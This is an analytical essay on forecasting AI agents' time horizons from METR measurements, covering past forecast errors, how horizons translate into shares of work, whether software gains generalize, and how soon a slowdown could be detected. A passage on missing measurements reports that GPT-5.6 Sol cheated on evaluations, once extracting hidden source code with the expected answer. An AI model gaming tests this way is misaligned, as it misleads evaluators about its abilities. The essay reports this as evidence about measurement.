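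By March, Cotra thought her January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. If the horizon keeps growing from 40 hours in September at METR's latest rate, it will be about 80 hours at the end of December. Her January median was therefore probably too low by a factor of about three, and her March guess may be slightly too high.

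By contrast, forecasts of very fast progress in 2025 were too high. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% in August 2025. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, a commenter noted that the score had risen only from roughly 64% when the scenario came out to about 75%. That is about half the predicted gain, whether in percentage points or in log-odds. Another commenter noted that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than one hour the following February.

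Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. In December 2025, their group had pushed its forecast for full coding automation back by three to five years. Within a year it began moving the forecast earlier, and it now estimates that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

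Forecasts have therefore tended to predict too little progress, mainly when people extended the long-run trend. Most of these errors come from the faster growth since about 2024, so they don't show that forecasters will always be too cautious. Anyone who now extends the 3.6-month rate already accounts for that faster growth, and would predict too much progress if growth returned to its former pace.

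### From a horizon to a share of the work

A forecast of when agents will reach a one-month horizon isn't a forecast of when they will take over a programmer's job. The tasks used to measure the horizon are well specified, and their length is the time a newcomer takes to do them. An agent also fails half of the tasks whose length equals its 50% horizon.

Correcting for the last two differences can add years to a forecast. An employer who wants 80% success needs an agent whose 50% horizon is about five times as long as the task. Staff who know the code may also be ten times as fast as a newcomer, near the middle of METR's range of 5 to 18. Together, these corrections multiply the required horizon by 50, or 5.6 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, that moves the forecast date for month-long work tasks from June 2027 to June 2029. The second factor is probably smaller for long tasks, because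 a newcomer has time to learn the code during a month of work. If that factor is two instead of ten, the date is August 2028.

The lengths of the tasks in a job matter too. Suppose a team of ten works 20,000 hours a year, split evenly among tasks of four lengths. The success rates below use the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example of METR's curve.

| Task length | Tasks per year | Share of hours | Success with a 40-hour horizon | Success with a 167-hour horizon |
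|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10,000 | 25% | 98% | 99% |
| 4 hours | 1,250 | 25% | 88% | 96% |
| 40 hours | 125 | 25% | 50% | 78% |
| 167 hours | 30 | 25% | 22% | 50% |

An agent with a 40-hour horizon can do 96% of the team's tasks, but these take up only 65% of the team's working hours. An agent with a 167-hour horizon can do 99% of the tasks, which take up 81% of the hours. If running the agent and checking its work took almost no time, people could concentrate on the remaining tasks, and the team could produce at most about five times as much as before.

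The team might delegate only the kinds of task at which the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time. It would then hand over the two shortest kinds, which make up half of its hours, both before and after two doublings of the horizon. A small further gain would add the 40-hour tasks all at once. Steady growth in the horizon can therefore produce sudden changes in how much work agents take over.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses growth in the horizon to estimate the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks longer than t is proportional to t^(−k). Each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so the share it can do approaches 100% without reaching it.

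Under this rule, the remaining hours of work fall more slowly than the number of remaining tasks, because the tasks that remain are the long ones. If k were 1.5, each doubling would remove 65% of the remaining tasks but only 29% of the remaining hours. At 129 days per doubling, the share of tasks remaining would take 16 months to fall from 50% to 1%, while the share of hours remaining would take four years.

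## Whether gains on software tasks are progress toward general intelligence

A longer time horizon on software tasks is evidence about AI in general only if skill at software comes with other abilities or helps produce them. Whether it does depends partly on what general intelligence means, and people who disagree often start from different definitions.

### What general intelligence means

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By this definition, gains on software tasks count as progress in proportion to software's share of the economy, unless the same agents can also do other jobs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks it covers hardly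 test the skills those jobs need.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive abilities, based on a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. The abilities include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and storing new long-term memories, and each counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, but both scored close to zero on storing memories. An agent could get full marks on every ability that programming draws on and still fall well short of 100%, however long its time horizon.

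François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Suppose two agents each fix 80% of the bugs in a test, but the first practised on a million similar bugs and the second on ten. They would get the same score, but Chollet would call the second far more intelligent. Gains that come from training agents on more programming tasks are hardly progress by his definition, although they could be large progress by OpenAI's definition.

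The argument that software gains lead to general intelligence rests on three claims. The first is that these gains reflect a broad ability that also shows up on other kinds of tasks. The second is that software skill is enough to automate AI research, which would develop whatever abilities are still missing. The third is that the methods that worked for software will also close the remaining gaps. The claims are partly independent, since automated research could close the gaps even if today's gains turned out to be narrow.

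### Do other abilities improve at the same rate?

In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics, computer use and self-driving. Many had only an overall score for each agent, so METR calculated the horizon from that score by assuming that success falls with task length as it does on METR's own tasks, with a slope of 0.6.

If every task takes a person two minutes and an agent passes 40% of them, the log-odds of success are −0.41. Dividing by a slope of 0.6 puts the agent's horizon 0.68 halvings below two minutes, at 75 seconds. A slope of 0.3 would put it at 47 seconds, so these horizons are rougher than METR's usual ones.

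| Area | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |

METR found no area where growth was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use seemed to be following software with a delay of just under two years, which is what the 50-fold gap between them amounts to at four months per doubling. Some of the gap may come from clumsy tools. OSWorld, which introduced a benchmark of desktop tasks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

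If the gap between software and computer use has stayed the same, the 40-hour software horizon of September 2026 would correspond to a computer-use horizon of 24 to 60 minutes. A much shorter computer-use horizon would mean that computer use is falling behind, and a longer one would mean that it is catching up. METR studied too few areas with short horizons to tell which was more likely.

Self-driving has improved more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year, a rate at which a 50-fold improvement takes more than nine years. It was the only area in which METR used real-world data instead of a benchmark. The agreement among growth rates therefore comes entirely from benchmarks, and METR suspects that people tend to build benchmarks for areas where progress is about to happen. Driving differs from office work in many ways, though, so one slow case doesn't show that all real-world work improves slowly.

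In some areas, the time a task takes a human isn't a usable scale of difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, mostly because questions about longer videos aren't much harder. Pay is no better as a scale, since OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones in a benchmark of freelance programming. So even within software, agents may not progress steadily towards more valuable work.

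Similar growth rates across areas may reflect a general ability that lifts every score, or developers may have trained models for each area separately. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose answers a computer can't easily verify.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, provides better evidence of breadth. It tests agents on real paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

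The odds of success rose 27-fold in about a year, or tenfold if Fable 5.2 is left out. If success on these projects falls with length as it does on METR's tasks, a 27-fold rise is 5.5 doublings of the horizon, compared with about 3.4 at METR's latest rate for software. Nobody has measured how steeply success falls with length on these projects, and with a slope of 1 the rise would be 3.3 doublings. Either way, agents seem to have improved about as fast on this work as on software, or faster.

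This is hard to explain if agents have only become better at passing automatic tests. But the projects come with a client's brief, and the index leaves out work that requires talking with the client or working in a team. So although it covers many trades, it doesn't test whether an agent can decide what is worth doing.

Robotics is even further from software. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper from Grid Robotics, reports that within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, general models with suitable scaffolds matched or beat purpose-trained control systems on many robotics benchmarks. In an early evaluation, Astra outperformed such systems on many tests without task-specific training. Until then, a major line of research had tried to make robots more adaptable by collecting more robot data.

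Programming skill can carry over quite directly to robotics. In some systems, the model writes a short program that moves the robot, checks the result and writes the next one. An agent asked to fetch a cup may see in the camera image that its grip missed, view the cup from another side and try again, much as a coding agent responds to a failed test.

The robotics results are difficult to compare because the tests differed in the information Astra had about the tasks and the number of actions it could take. Robots also have to react quickly, and some of their mistakes are irreversible, whereas a coding agent can usually restore the old file. The evidence so far therefore supports a broad ability to plan and correct errors, but results vary greatly between kinds of work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

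### Could automated research supply the rest?

If agents could do AI research, they might build the abilities they lack. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives this idea some support, because METR attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. According to Cotra, if that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted details on that point.

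In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each improvement speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement 15% as large. An initial gain of 1 would then lead to gains of 0.15, 0.02 and so on, and the total would approach 1.18. If each improvement produced another at least as large, the total would grow without limit.

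Naam published this in September, before METR's assessment, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing so too. But a doubled rate of progress doesn't refute him, because AI may already make research much faster while each new improvement adds little to that speed, or while the problems get harder as fast as the researchers get better. Progress that kept accelerating for several generations of models, without a matching rise in computing power and staff, would count against his estimate, while a speed-up that happened only once would count against Cotra's extrapolation.

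AI research also involves more than programming. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that a more confident judgement would require more time and harder tests.

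Those weaknesses matter a great deal for a system that is supposed to develop the abilities it lacks on its own. An automated researcher can try thousands of ways to raise a score, but to improve a model's judgement it would first need a way to tell good judgement from bad.

### METR's judgement tasks

Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's November update that the abilities that AI research depends on are becoming harder to measure as they improve. This is partly due to new tasks that require judgement and can't be graded by a program.

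When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

Newsroom America and Faisal both report that none of the designs was good enough to use, which sounds worse than METR's own labels. The accounts may be compatible, since a design can be borderline acceptable as a piece of work and still not be worth running. METR's labels are the better guide to progress, because "not good enough to use" covers both hopeless designs and nearly usable ones.

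The labels don't give a rate of improvement. The step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be large or small, so we can't compare it with a doubling of the time horizon.

Small samples make this worse. If a model produces ten designs and none is usable, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Lowering that limit to 5% would take nearly 60 designs with none usable, and a researcher would have to read each one. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study, and especially to quantify, and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

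In another of the new tasks, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, in its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5. Such ratings make judgement easier to measure, because a computer can compare a model's ratings with people's. But the test then rewards agreement with the human raters, so a model that became a better judge of arguments than they were could get a lower score.

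Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He said that a fuller understanding would take much more work of this kind. Two tasks are weak evidence for a claim about judgement in general, but the results fit what METR saw in Mythos 5, which was much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to aim for.

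### Work that no program can check

Sceptics argue that this pattern arises because developers get much of their progress from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, and some kinds of work are far easier to grade this way than others. A developer that runs 1,000 copies of a model for a year would get about 53 million graded attempts at fixing bugs if each attempt took ten minutes, including tests, but only 2,000 graded attempts at choosing a research direction if each verdict took six months.

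Measurement, like training, favors tasks that are easy to check. Naam argues that tests a machine can mark as right or wrong select for clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work. METR largely agrees, noting that almost any benchmark task is inexpensive to run and grade, which also makes it well suited to reinforcement learning. METR could not tell whether performance on real tasks lags by a constant factor or improves at a slower rate.

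Agents may also improve at work that has no automatic test. Developers can collect human ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions to grade the agent where no test exists. Long projects with vague goals also contain many steps that a program can check, such as whether an experiment ran correctly. Skills learned on checkable tasks may also transfer to other work. An agent that has learned to notice its own mistakes while debugging might also notice them in a legal brief.

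A known weakness of training on predicted ratings is that a model can learn to produce work that merely looks good to the rater. Whether gains on software tasks transfer to other work is more important, and there is some evidence on this, though it is mixed. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which people grade, rose very quickly. METR's ratings of evaluation designs also improved. Even for OpenAI researchers' own requests, which are messier than benchmark tasks, the company's records show success rates rising within months.

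In all of these cases, developers may have trained for such work directly. A cleaner test would use a kind of work that no developer had trained for, with people grading the results of successive models. METR's design task could serve as that test for a while. If METR's researchers began to use AI designs routinely while most reinforcement learning still relied on automatic checks, transfer would be the natural explanation. If the designs stayed at "borderline" for another year while the software horizon doubled three more times, the sceptics' explanation would be much more plausible.

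### Learning on the job

A new employee is often of little use in the first month but valuable after a year. An AI agent's underlying model doesn't change as it works, so the agent starts each job where it started the last one, apart from any notes in its prompt. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, gives this as his main reason for doubting that AGI is near. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, which wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes were.

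METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve issues, which suggests that experience on a project can make people much faster. Time horizons compare agents with newcomers to a project, so an agent could have a very long horizon without ever gaining this advantage.

The usual argument is that agents need to learn on the job less than people do, because they read and write code far faster and can study a project afresh each time. A developer can also train the next model on what many copies of the last one encountered, so all the new copies share that experience in a way people can't. But neither helps much with things that nobody wrote down, like why a team abandoned an earlier design.

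Notes may also work better than the saxophone comparison suggests. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a system called Harness VLA in which adding a memory of earlier attempts to the scaffold greatly improved performance, although the models that planned and controlled the robot stayed the same. Such an improvement may be enough for OpenAI's definition, which depends on whether the work gets done. It would be weaker evidence of learning in Chollet's sense, unless the agent also picked up unfamiliar skills from few examples.

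A fairly simple test could show whether agents learn on the job. Researchers could give an agent 20 related tasks in one private code base, let it keep notes, and compare its results on the last few tasks with those of a fresh agent given only those tasks. If the experienced agent were several times faster, or could do tasks several times longer, the objection that agents don't learn on the job would be much weaker for software. If it did no better, then agents that can complete tasks that would take a newcomer a week could still be poor substitutes for an employee who has been there five years.

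### Ability and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different kind of scepticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting those products adopted across the economy. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

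They are also wary of inferring a model's usefulness from its test scores. Passing the bar exam shows little about whether a model can do most of a lawyer's daily work, much of which is open-ended and hard to score.

Slow adoption doesn't by itself show that agents lack general intelligence, since an agent able to do most jobs would meet OpenAI's definition even if few employers used it. But agents may gain some abilities only through use. A developer can't find out how an agent handles rare hospital emergencies without putting it in hospitals, and safety limits how fast that can happen. Self-driving, which has a 20-month doubling time, may be an early example.

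The barriers to adoption are much lower inside AI companies. Their researchers can adopt a new model within days, and a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone. So if automated AI research could supply the missing abilities, it could do so well before the rest of the economy adopts today's agents. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption doesn't rule this out, so their disagreement with Cotra is mostly about how much AI research depends on judgement and on slow contact with the outside world.

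Their position would be hard to defend if hospitals, courts and banks let agents make consequential decisions without review within a year or two of agents becoming able to make them. It would be much stronger if AI companies, which have every reason to delegate work to agents, still needed people to steer most of that work several years from now. In October 2026, about 88% of code changes at Google still needed people to steer them.

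## What counts as a slowdown and how soon data could show it

A slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate of improvement, and a plateau is a rate near zero. Growth in time horizons is usually measured in doublings per year, so agents' time horizons can keep getting longer during a slowdown. If the growth rate halved, it could take anywhere from a few months to well over a year for the measurements to show it.

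### Four patterns on a logarithmic chart

Suppose the best agents have a 40-hour horizon that has been doubling every four months. The table shows the horizon in hours if that trend continues and under four hypothetical departures from it.

| Month | Old trend | Doubles every 8 months | Gains 40 hours every 4 months | Ceiling of 200 hours | Pause, then jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
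| 4 | 80 | 57 | 80 | 67 | 40 |
| 8 | 160 | 80 | 120 | 100 | 40 |
| 12 | 320 | 113 | 160 | 133 | 320 |
| 16 | 640 | 160 | 200 | 160 | 640 |
| 24 | 2,560 | 320 | 280 | 188 | 2,560 |

If the doubling time lengthens, the line on a logarithmic chart bends once and then stays straight at half the old slope. Growth by a fixed number of hours gives a curve that keeps flattening, because adding 40 hours is a full doubling at first but less than a quarter of a doubling by month 24. On a linear chart, the same series is a straight line, so a reader would see no slowdown. A ceiling also produces a flattening curve, which becomes horizontal just below 200 hours.

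A pause followed by a jump looks like a step on a graph. At month 8 it looks worse than any of the other three cases, but in this example the jump returns agents to the original trend, so the average rate over two years is unchanged and there was no slowdown. After a smaller jump, agents would improve at the old rate but stay some months behind the original trend permanently.

The first three patterns are hard to tell apart. At month 16 their horizons are 160, 200 and 160 hours, a difference of at most a third of a doubling, and METR's intervals for recent models are several times wider than that. Yet the first pattern would reach a horizon of a working year (2,000 hours) after almost four years, the second after 16 years, and the third never.

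Whether progress has slowed also depends on the baseline. If the doubling time were eight months, progress would be less than half as fast as at METR's latest rate, but only a little slower than at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported.

### Does a slowdown depend on the scale?

Lewis argued in August 2026 that claims such as "accelerating" and "hitting the wall" need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. He thinks no measure of AI ability has such units. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, just as someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4.

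His main example is METR's data. He finds that each extra 6 percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that a model solves corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon. The same results therefore curve upward when plotted in hours but rise in roughly straight lines when plotted in percentage points. The next table applies this conversion to an invented series.

| Month | Horizon (hours) | Hours gained | Tasks solved | Points gained |
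|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | | 60% | |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 66% | 6 |
| 8 | 14 | 6 | 71% | 5 |
| 12 | 22 | 8 | 75% | 4 |
| 16 | 32 | 10 | 78% | 3 |

Progress is speeding up when measured by task length in hours, but slowing when measured by score in percentage points. Task length also shows a slowdown on a logarithmic chart, because each doubling takes longer than the last. More than a fifth of the tasks remain unsolved, so scores aren't flattening for lack of remaining tasks, as they do near 100%.

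Lewis thinks measuring ability in hours exaggerates recent gains. He puts the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 at 293 and 719 minutes. If ability rose in proportion to hours, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He thinks the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. For example, he would need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer far sooner, but he doubts the student is better at mathematics by the same multiple.

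Capability indices don't solve the problem, because their formula uses the same basic shape for every benchmark's success curve. If the true shapes differ, an index could keep rising steadily after real progress had stalled, as long as each new benchmark separated models more finely than the last.

One reply is that people care about hours. An employer with a month-long project wants to know whether an agent can finish it, regardless of how abilities are spaced on a scale. Lewis accepts that time horizons have a true zero and are easy to interpret, and that "twice as long" is a reasonable proxy for "twice as productive". But he objects that time horizons are only loosely linked to productivity in practice, and he considers economic measures, such as what customers will pay for a better model, the least bad option.

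Lewis's argument mainly weakens claims about partial slowdowns, which are the claims people are most likely to make. The date on which agents pass a 167-hour horizon is the same whether the chart shows hours, doublings or points, so a milestone that arrives a year late is late on every scale, though the forecast it missed did depend on a choice of scale. A complete stop doesn't depend on the scale either, because if new models are no better than old ones at anything, the rate of improvement is zero in any units.

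Agreement between scales is also evidence that a change is real. If time horizons, capability indices and success rates on freelance projects all changed pace in the same few months, a flaw in one scale would be unlikely to explain it. But Lewis doubts that past agreement was independent. Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index both began rising faster around 2024, at about the time both moved to different kinds of tasks. METR's results shifted from tasks lasting seconds to longer ones, and benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Either change could make steady progress look like an acceleration. He calls this evidence far from conclusive.

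The same effect could produce a false slowdown. If the long tasks in METR's November set separate models less sharply than the older tasks, the line could bend downward with no change in the rate of progress. Comparing developers would help distinguish this from a real slowdown. If one developer's best horizon is 40 hours and another's is 10, and both lines bend in the same month, a distortion at one point on the scale can't explain both bends.

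### How long would a slowdown take to show?

After a change of rate, horizons fall steadily further behind the old trend:

gap in doublings = months × (1 ÷ old doubling time − 1 ÷ new doubling time)

If the doubling time goes from four months to eight, the gap between the old trend and the new one grows by one doubling every eight months. A single new model falls clearly below the old trend only if the gap exceeds the error in its measured horizon. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or about 1.8 on either side. The gap would take about 15 months to reach that size. If the error were half a doubling on either side, it would take four months.

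The table shows the same calculation for a smaller slowdown and for a plateau. The middle row uses METR's interval of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025.

| Error on either side | From 4 to 5 months | From 4 to 8 months | Growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 doublings | 10 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 1.1 doublings (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | 22 months | 9 months | 4 months |
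| 1.8 doublings (Opus 4.6) | 36 months | 15 months | 7 months |

If the growth rate had halved at the start of December 2026, the most precise of these measurements could show it in April 2027 and the least precise in March 2028. If the doubling time rose from four months to five, the change could easily go unnoticed for years, although the time horizon would take about six months longer to grow from 40 hours to a working year.

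For Opus 4.6, 15 months is probably too short. Its interval extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above, and the upper end has to fall below the old trend to show a slowdown, which would take about 20 months. But the estimates for different models share much of their error, and comparing a new model with older ones on the same tasks cancels part of it and shortens the wait.

Adding more long tasks would help most in detecting a slowdown sooner. The same halving of the growth rate would take 10 months to detect instead of 17 if the uncertainty interval were as narrow as the one for Opus 4.5 on METR's January 2026 tasks.

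The calculation assumes the old trend is known exactly. METR's January interval for growth since 2023 was 107 to 161 days per doubling, and over 15 months those two rates diverge by 1.4 doublings. If the error in the old trend is independent of the error in the new model's horizon, it adds only about a month to the wait to detect a slowdown. If both errors make the slowdown harder to detect, the wait is closer to two years.

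Release dates are also uneven. With a four-month doubling time, six months without a new leading model would leave the best available horizon 1.5 doublings below the trend. Halving the growth rate would produce the same gap after a year. The next release might close the whole gap.

Missing measurements have the same effect. METR's chart gained no new points between May and November 2026. During that time, METR (2026) began a time-horizon evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with that scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

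Developers have stronger models than the ones they release, so public results can miss an acceleration, as Mowshowitz points out about Anthropic. Public results can also show a false slowdown. If developers began holding models back for six months instead of two, public horizons would fall one doubling behind the trend even if research continued at full speed. A constant delay would not affect the slope.

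Checking every new model also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each has a 2.5% chance of falling clearly below the trend by luck, and the errors are independent, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one of the next 11 will. Several low results in a row, from different developers, would be much better evidence of a slowdown than one.

### Three past alarms

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped, and commentators wrote about a scaling "wall". METR had not yet published any time horizons, but its later measurements show a pause before those reports. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon about 1.7 doublings below where it would have been if growth had continued from GPT-4 at the long-run rate.

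The pause ended soon afterwards. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, and Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that its benchmark results far exceeded expectations, although the eventual release was slower and less impressive than the demonstration had suggested. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. The long-run rate from GPT-4 would have given 44 minutes, so the jump more than made up for the pause. The reports may still have been right about pretraining, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell only slowly until 2026, but they were a poor guide to what agents would be able to do.

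People suspected a slowdown for the second time when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, which tdo listed beside 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous leader, and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. Many readers found the result disappointing. ryan_greenblatt subtitled his post on the year's results "AGI before 2029 now seems substantially less likely".

From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every 197 days, almost exactly the long-run pace. From Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, the rate was one doubling about every three months. Neither figure shows growth falling below its historical rate. GPT-5 mainly fell short of the hope that reinforcement learning would produce much faster growth. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested another reason for the modest result: OpenAI had aimed for a model that was cheap to run instead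 of the strongest it could build.

Growth was slowest in the next stretch. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on November 19, 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. The table shows growth from o3 in April to three later models, all on METR's original tasks.

| Later model | Release in 2025 | Horizon | Days per doubling since o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7 | 2 h 17 min | 197 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19 | 2 h 42 min | 266 |
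| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24 | 4 h 49 min | 134 |

On November 19, the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was too wide to establish a slowdown, although the doubling time appeared to have lengthened to almost nine months. The interval was compatible with fast growth, since it included the 5 hours 16 minutes that doubling every four months from o3 would have produced. It also included o3's own 1 hour 32 minutes, so it was compatible with no growth.

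Whether growth looked slow also depended on the baseline. METR called the model an on-trend improvement over GPT-5, and CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* placed it, o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 one to three months ahead of the seven-month trend. Growth since o3 had been slower than that trend, but o3 had started well above it.

Opus 4.5 came out five days later and halved the apparent doubling time. The interval around its estimate was very wide, and its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, compared with 25 for GPT-5, so a sceptic could still have argued that reliability had stalled. Opus 4.6 then raised the 80% horizon to over an hour in February 2026.

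Three alarms are too few to show that the next one will be false. In the first, growth really had paused for more than a year. Someone with perfect measurements in May 2024 would have been right to report the pause, but could not have told from them that it was about to end.

### Telling a slowdown from a worn-out benchmark

When scores level off, the best test is to run the last few leading models on newer, harder tasks. If the gaps between the models' scores reappear, the old benchmark had become too easy to measure further progress. If the gaps stay small although many tasks remain unsolved, progress has probably slowed.

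In the next invented example, three leading models come out four months apart. Their scores follow METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, and the previous doubling time was four months.

| What has happened | Scores on old tasks | Scores on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Growth is unchanged | 94%, 97%, 98% | 20%, 31%, 45% |
| Doubling now takes 8 months | 94%, 96%, 97% | 20%, 25%, 31% |
| Growth has stopped | 94%, 94%, 94% | 20%, 20%, 20% |

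On the old tasks, the third model's score would differ by only about one point between steady growth and growth at half the rate. Detecting that difference would take roughly 1,000 tasks, and a few faulty ones could reverse the result. On the new tasks, the difference is 14 points, and about 100 tasks would be enough to detect it.

Testers should also run the older models on the new tasks, with equally good scaffolds, because measuring the rate of progress requires comparing a new model's score with those of earlier models. The leading models should solve some of the tasks but not most. Testers should confirm that people can solve the tasks, and should not select tasks because the newest model fails them.

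METR's chart went through a version of this test in 2026, after its original tasks had become too easy for the best models. Faisal reports that the horizon kept doubling at a fast rate on the longer tasks from November, as it should if the old tasks had become too easy and growth had not slowed. This result is weaker because the times humans need for the tasks are mostly estimates.

A slowdown could also affect only some kinds of work, as Naam claims for the tasks that companies give their own agents. New tasks that a program can check would not reveal this kind of slowdown. But if agents' scores kept rising on those tasks and stayed flat on a fixed sample of real requests, and agents still failed many of the solvable requests, the slowdown would be real but limited to work that is hard to check.

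## What drives the gains, and the signs that a driver is giving out

Time horizons can grow quickly because small gains in reliability make a large difference on long tasks. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. Halving the chance of a mistake to 0.5% doubles that to 138 steps. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but the same principle applies.

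Developers improve agents mainly by training models with more computing power, by using reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, by letting agents compute for longer on each task, and by using AI to find better methods. One of these drivers can weaken while the others keep the horizon growing. A slowdown could take more than a year to show up in the horizon, so it helps to watch each driver separately.

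### Training compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. With more of it, a developer can train a larger model on more text, and such models usually make fewer mistakes. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) cite an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. They also used tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate how much computing power OpenAI used for training and experiments from 2018 to 2025. That computing power grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, which grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months.

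In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Those methods improve as developers spend more computing power on experiments. Slower growth in computing power therefore does damage twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. The model reduces to a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

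Growth here means doublings per year. If computing power doubles half as often, the time horizon also doubles half as often. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a horizon of one working year takes 5.6 doublings, which is 3.3 years if each doubling takes seven months and 6.6 years if each takes fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with the same methods, so differences in horizon should mostly reflect differences in compute. Ten times as much compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship held reasonably well over four orders of magnitude. It levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because the larger Llama models had no more text to learn from than the small ones. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, so the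 check provides only modest support for the model.

Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans as of 2025, which implied that its computing power would grow at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They expect a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, they expect a seven-year delay.

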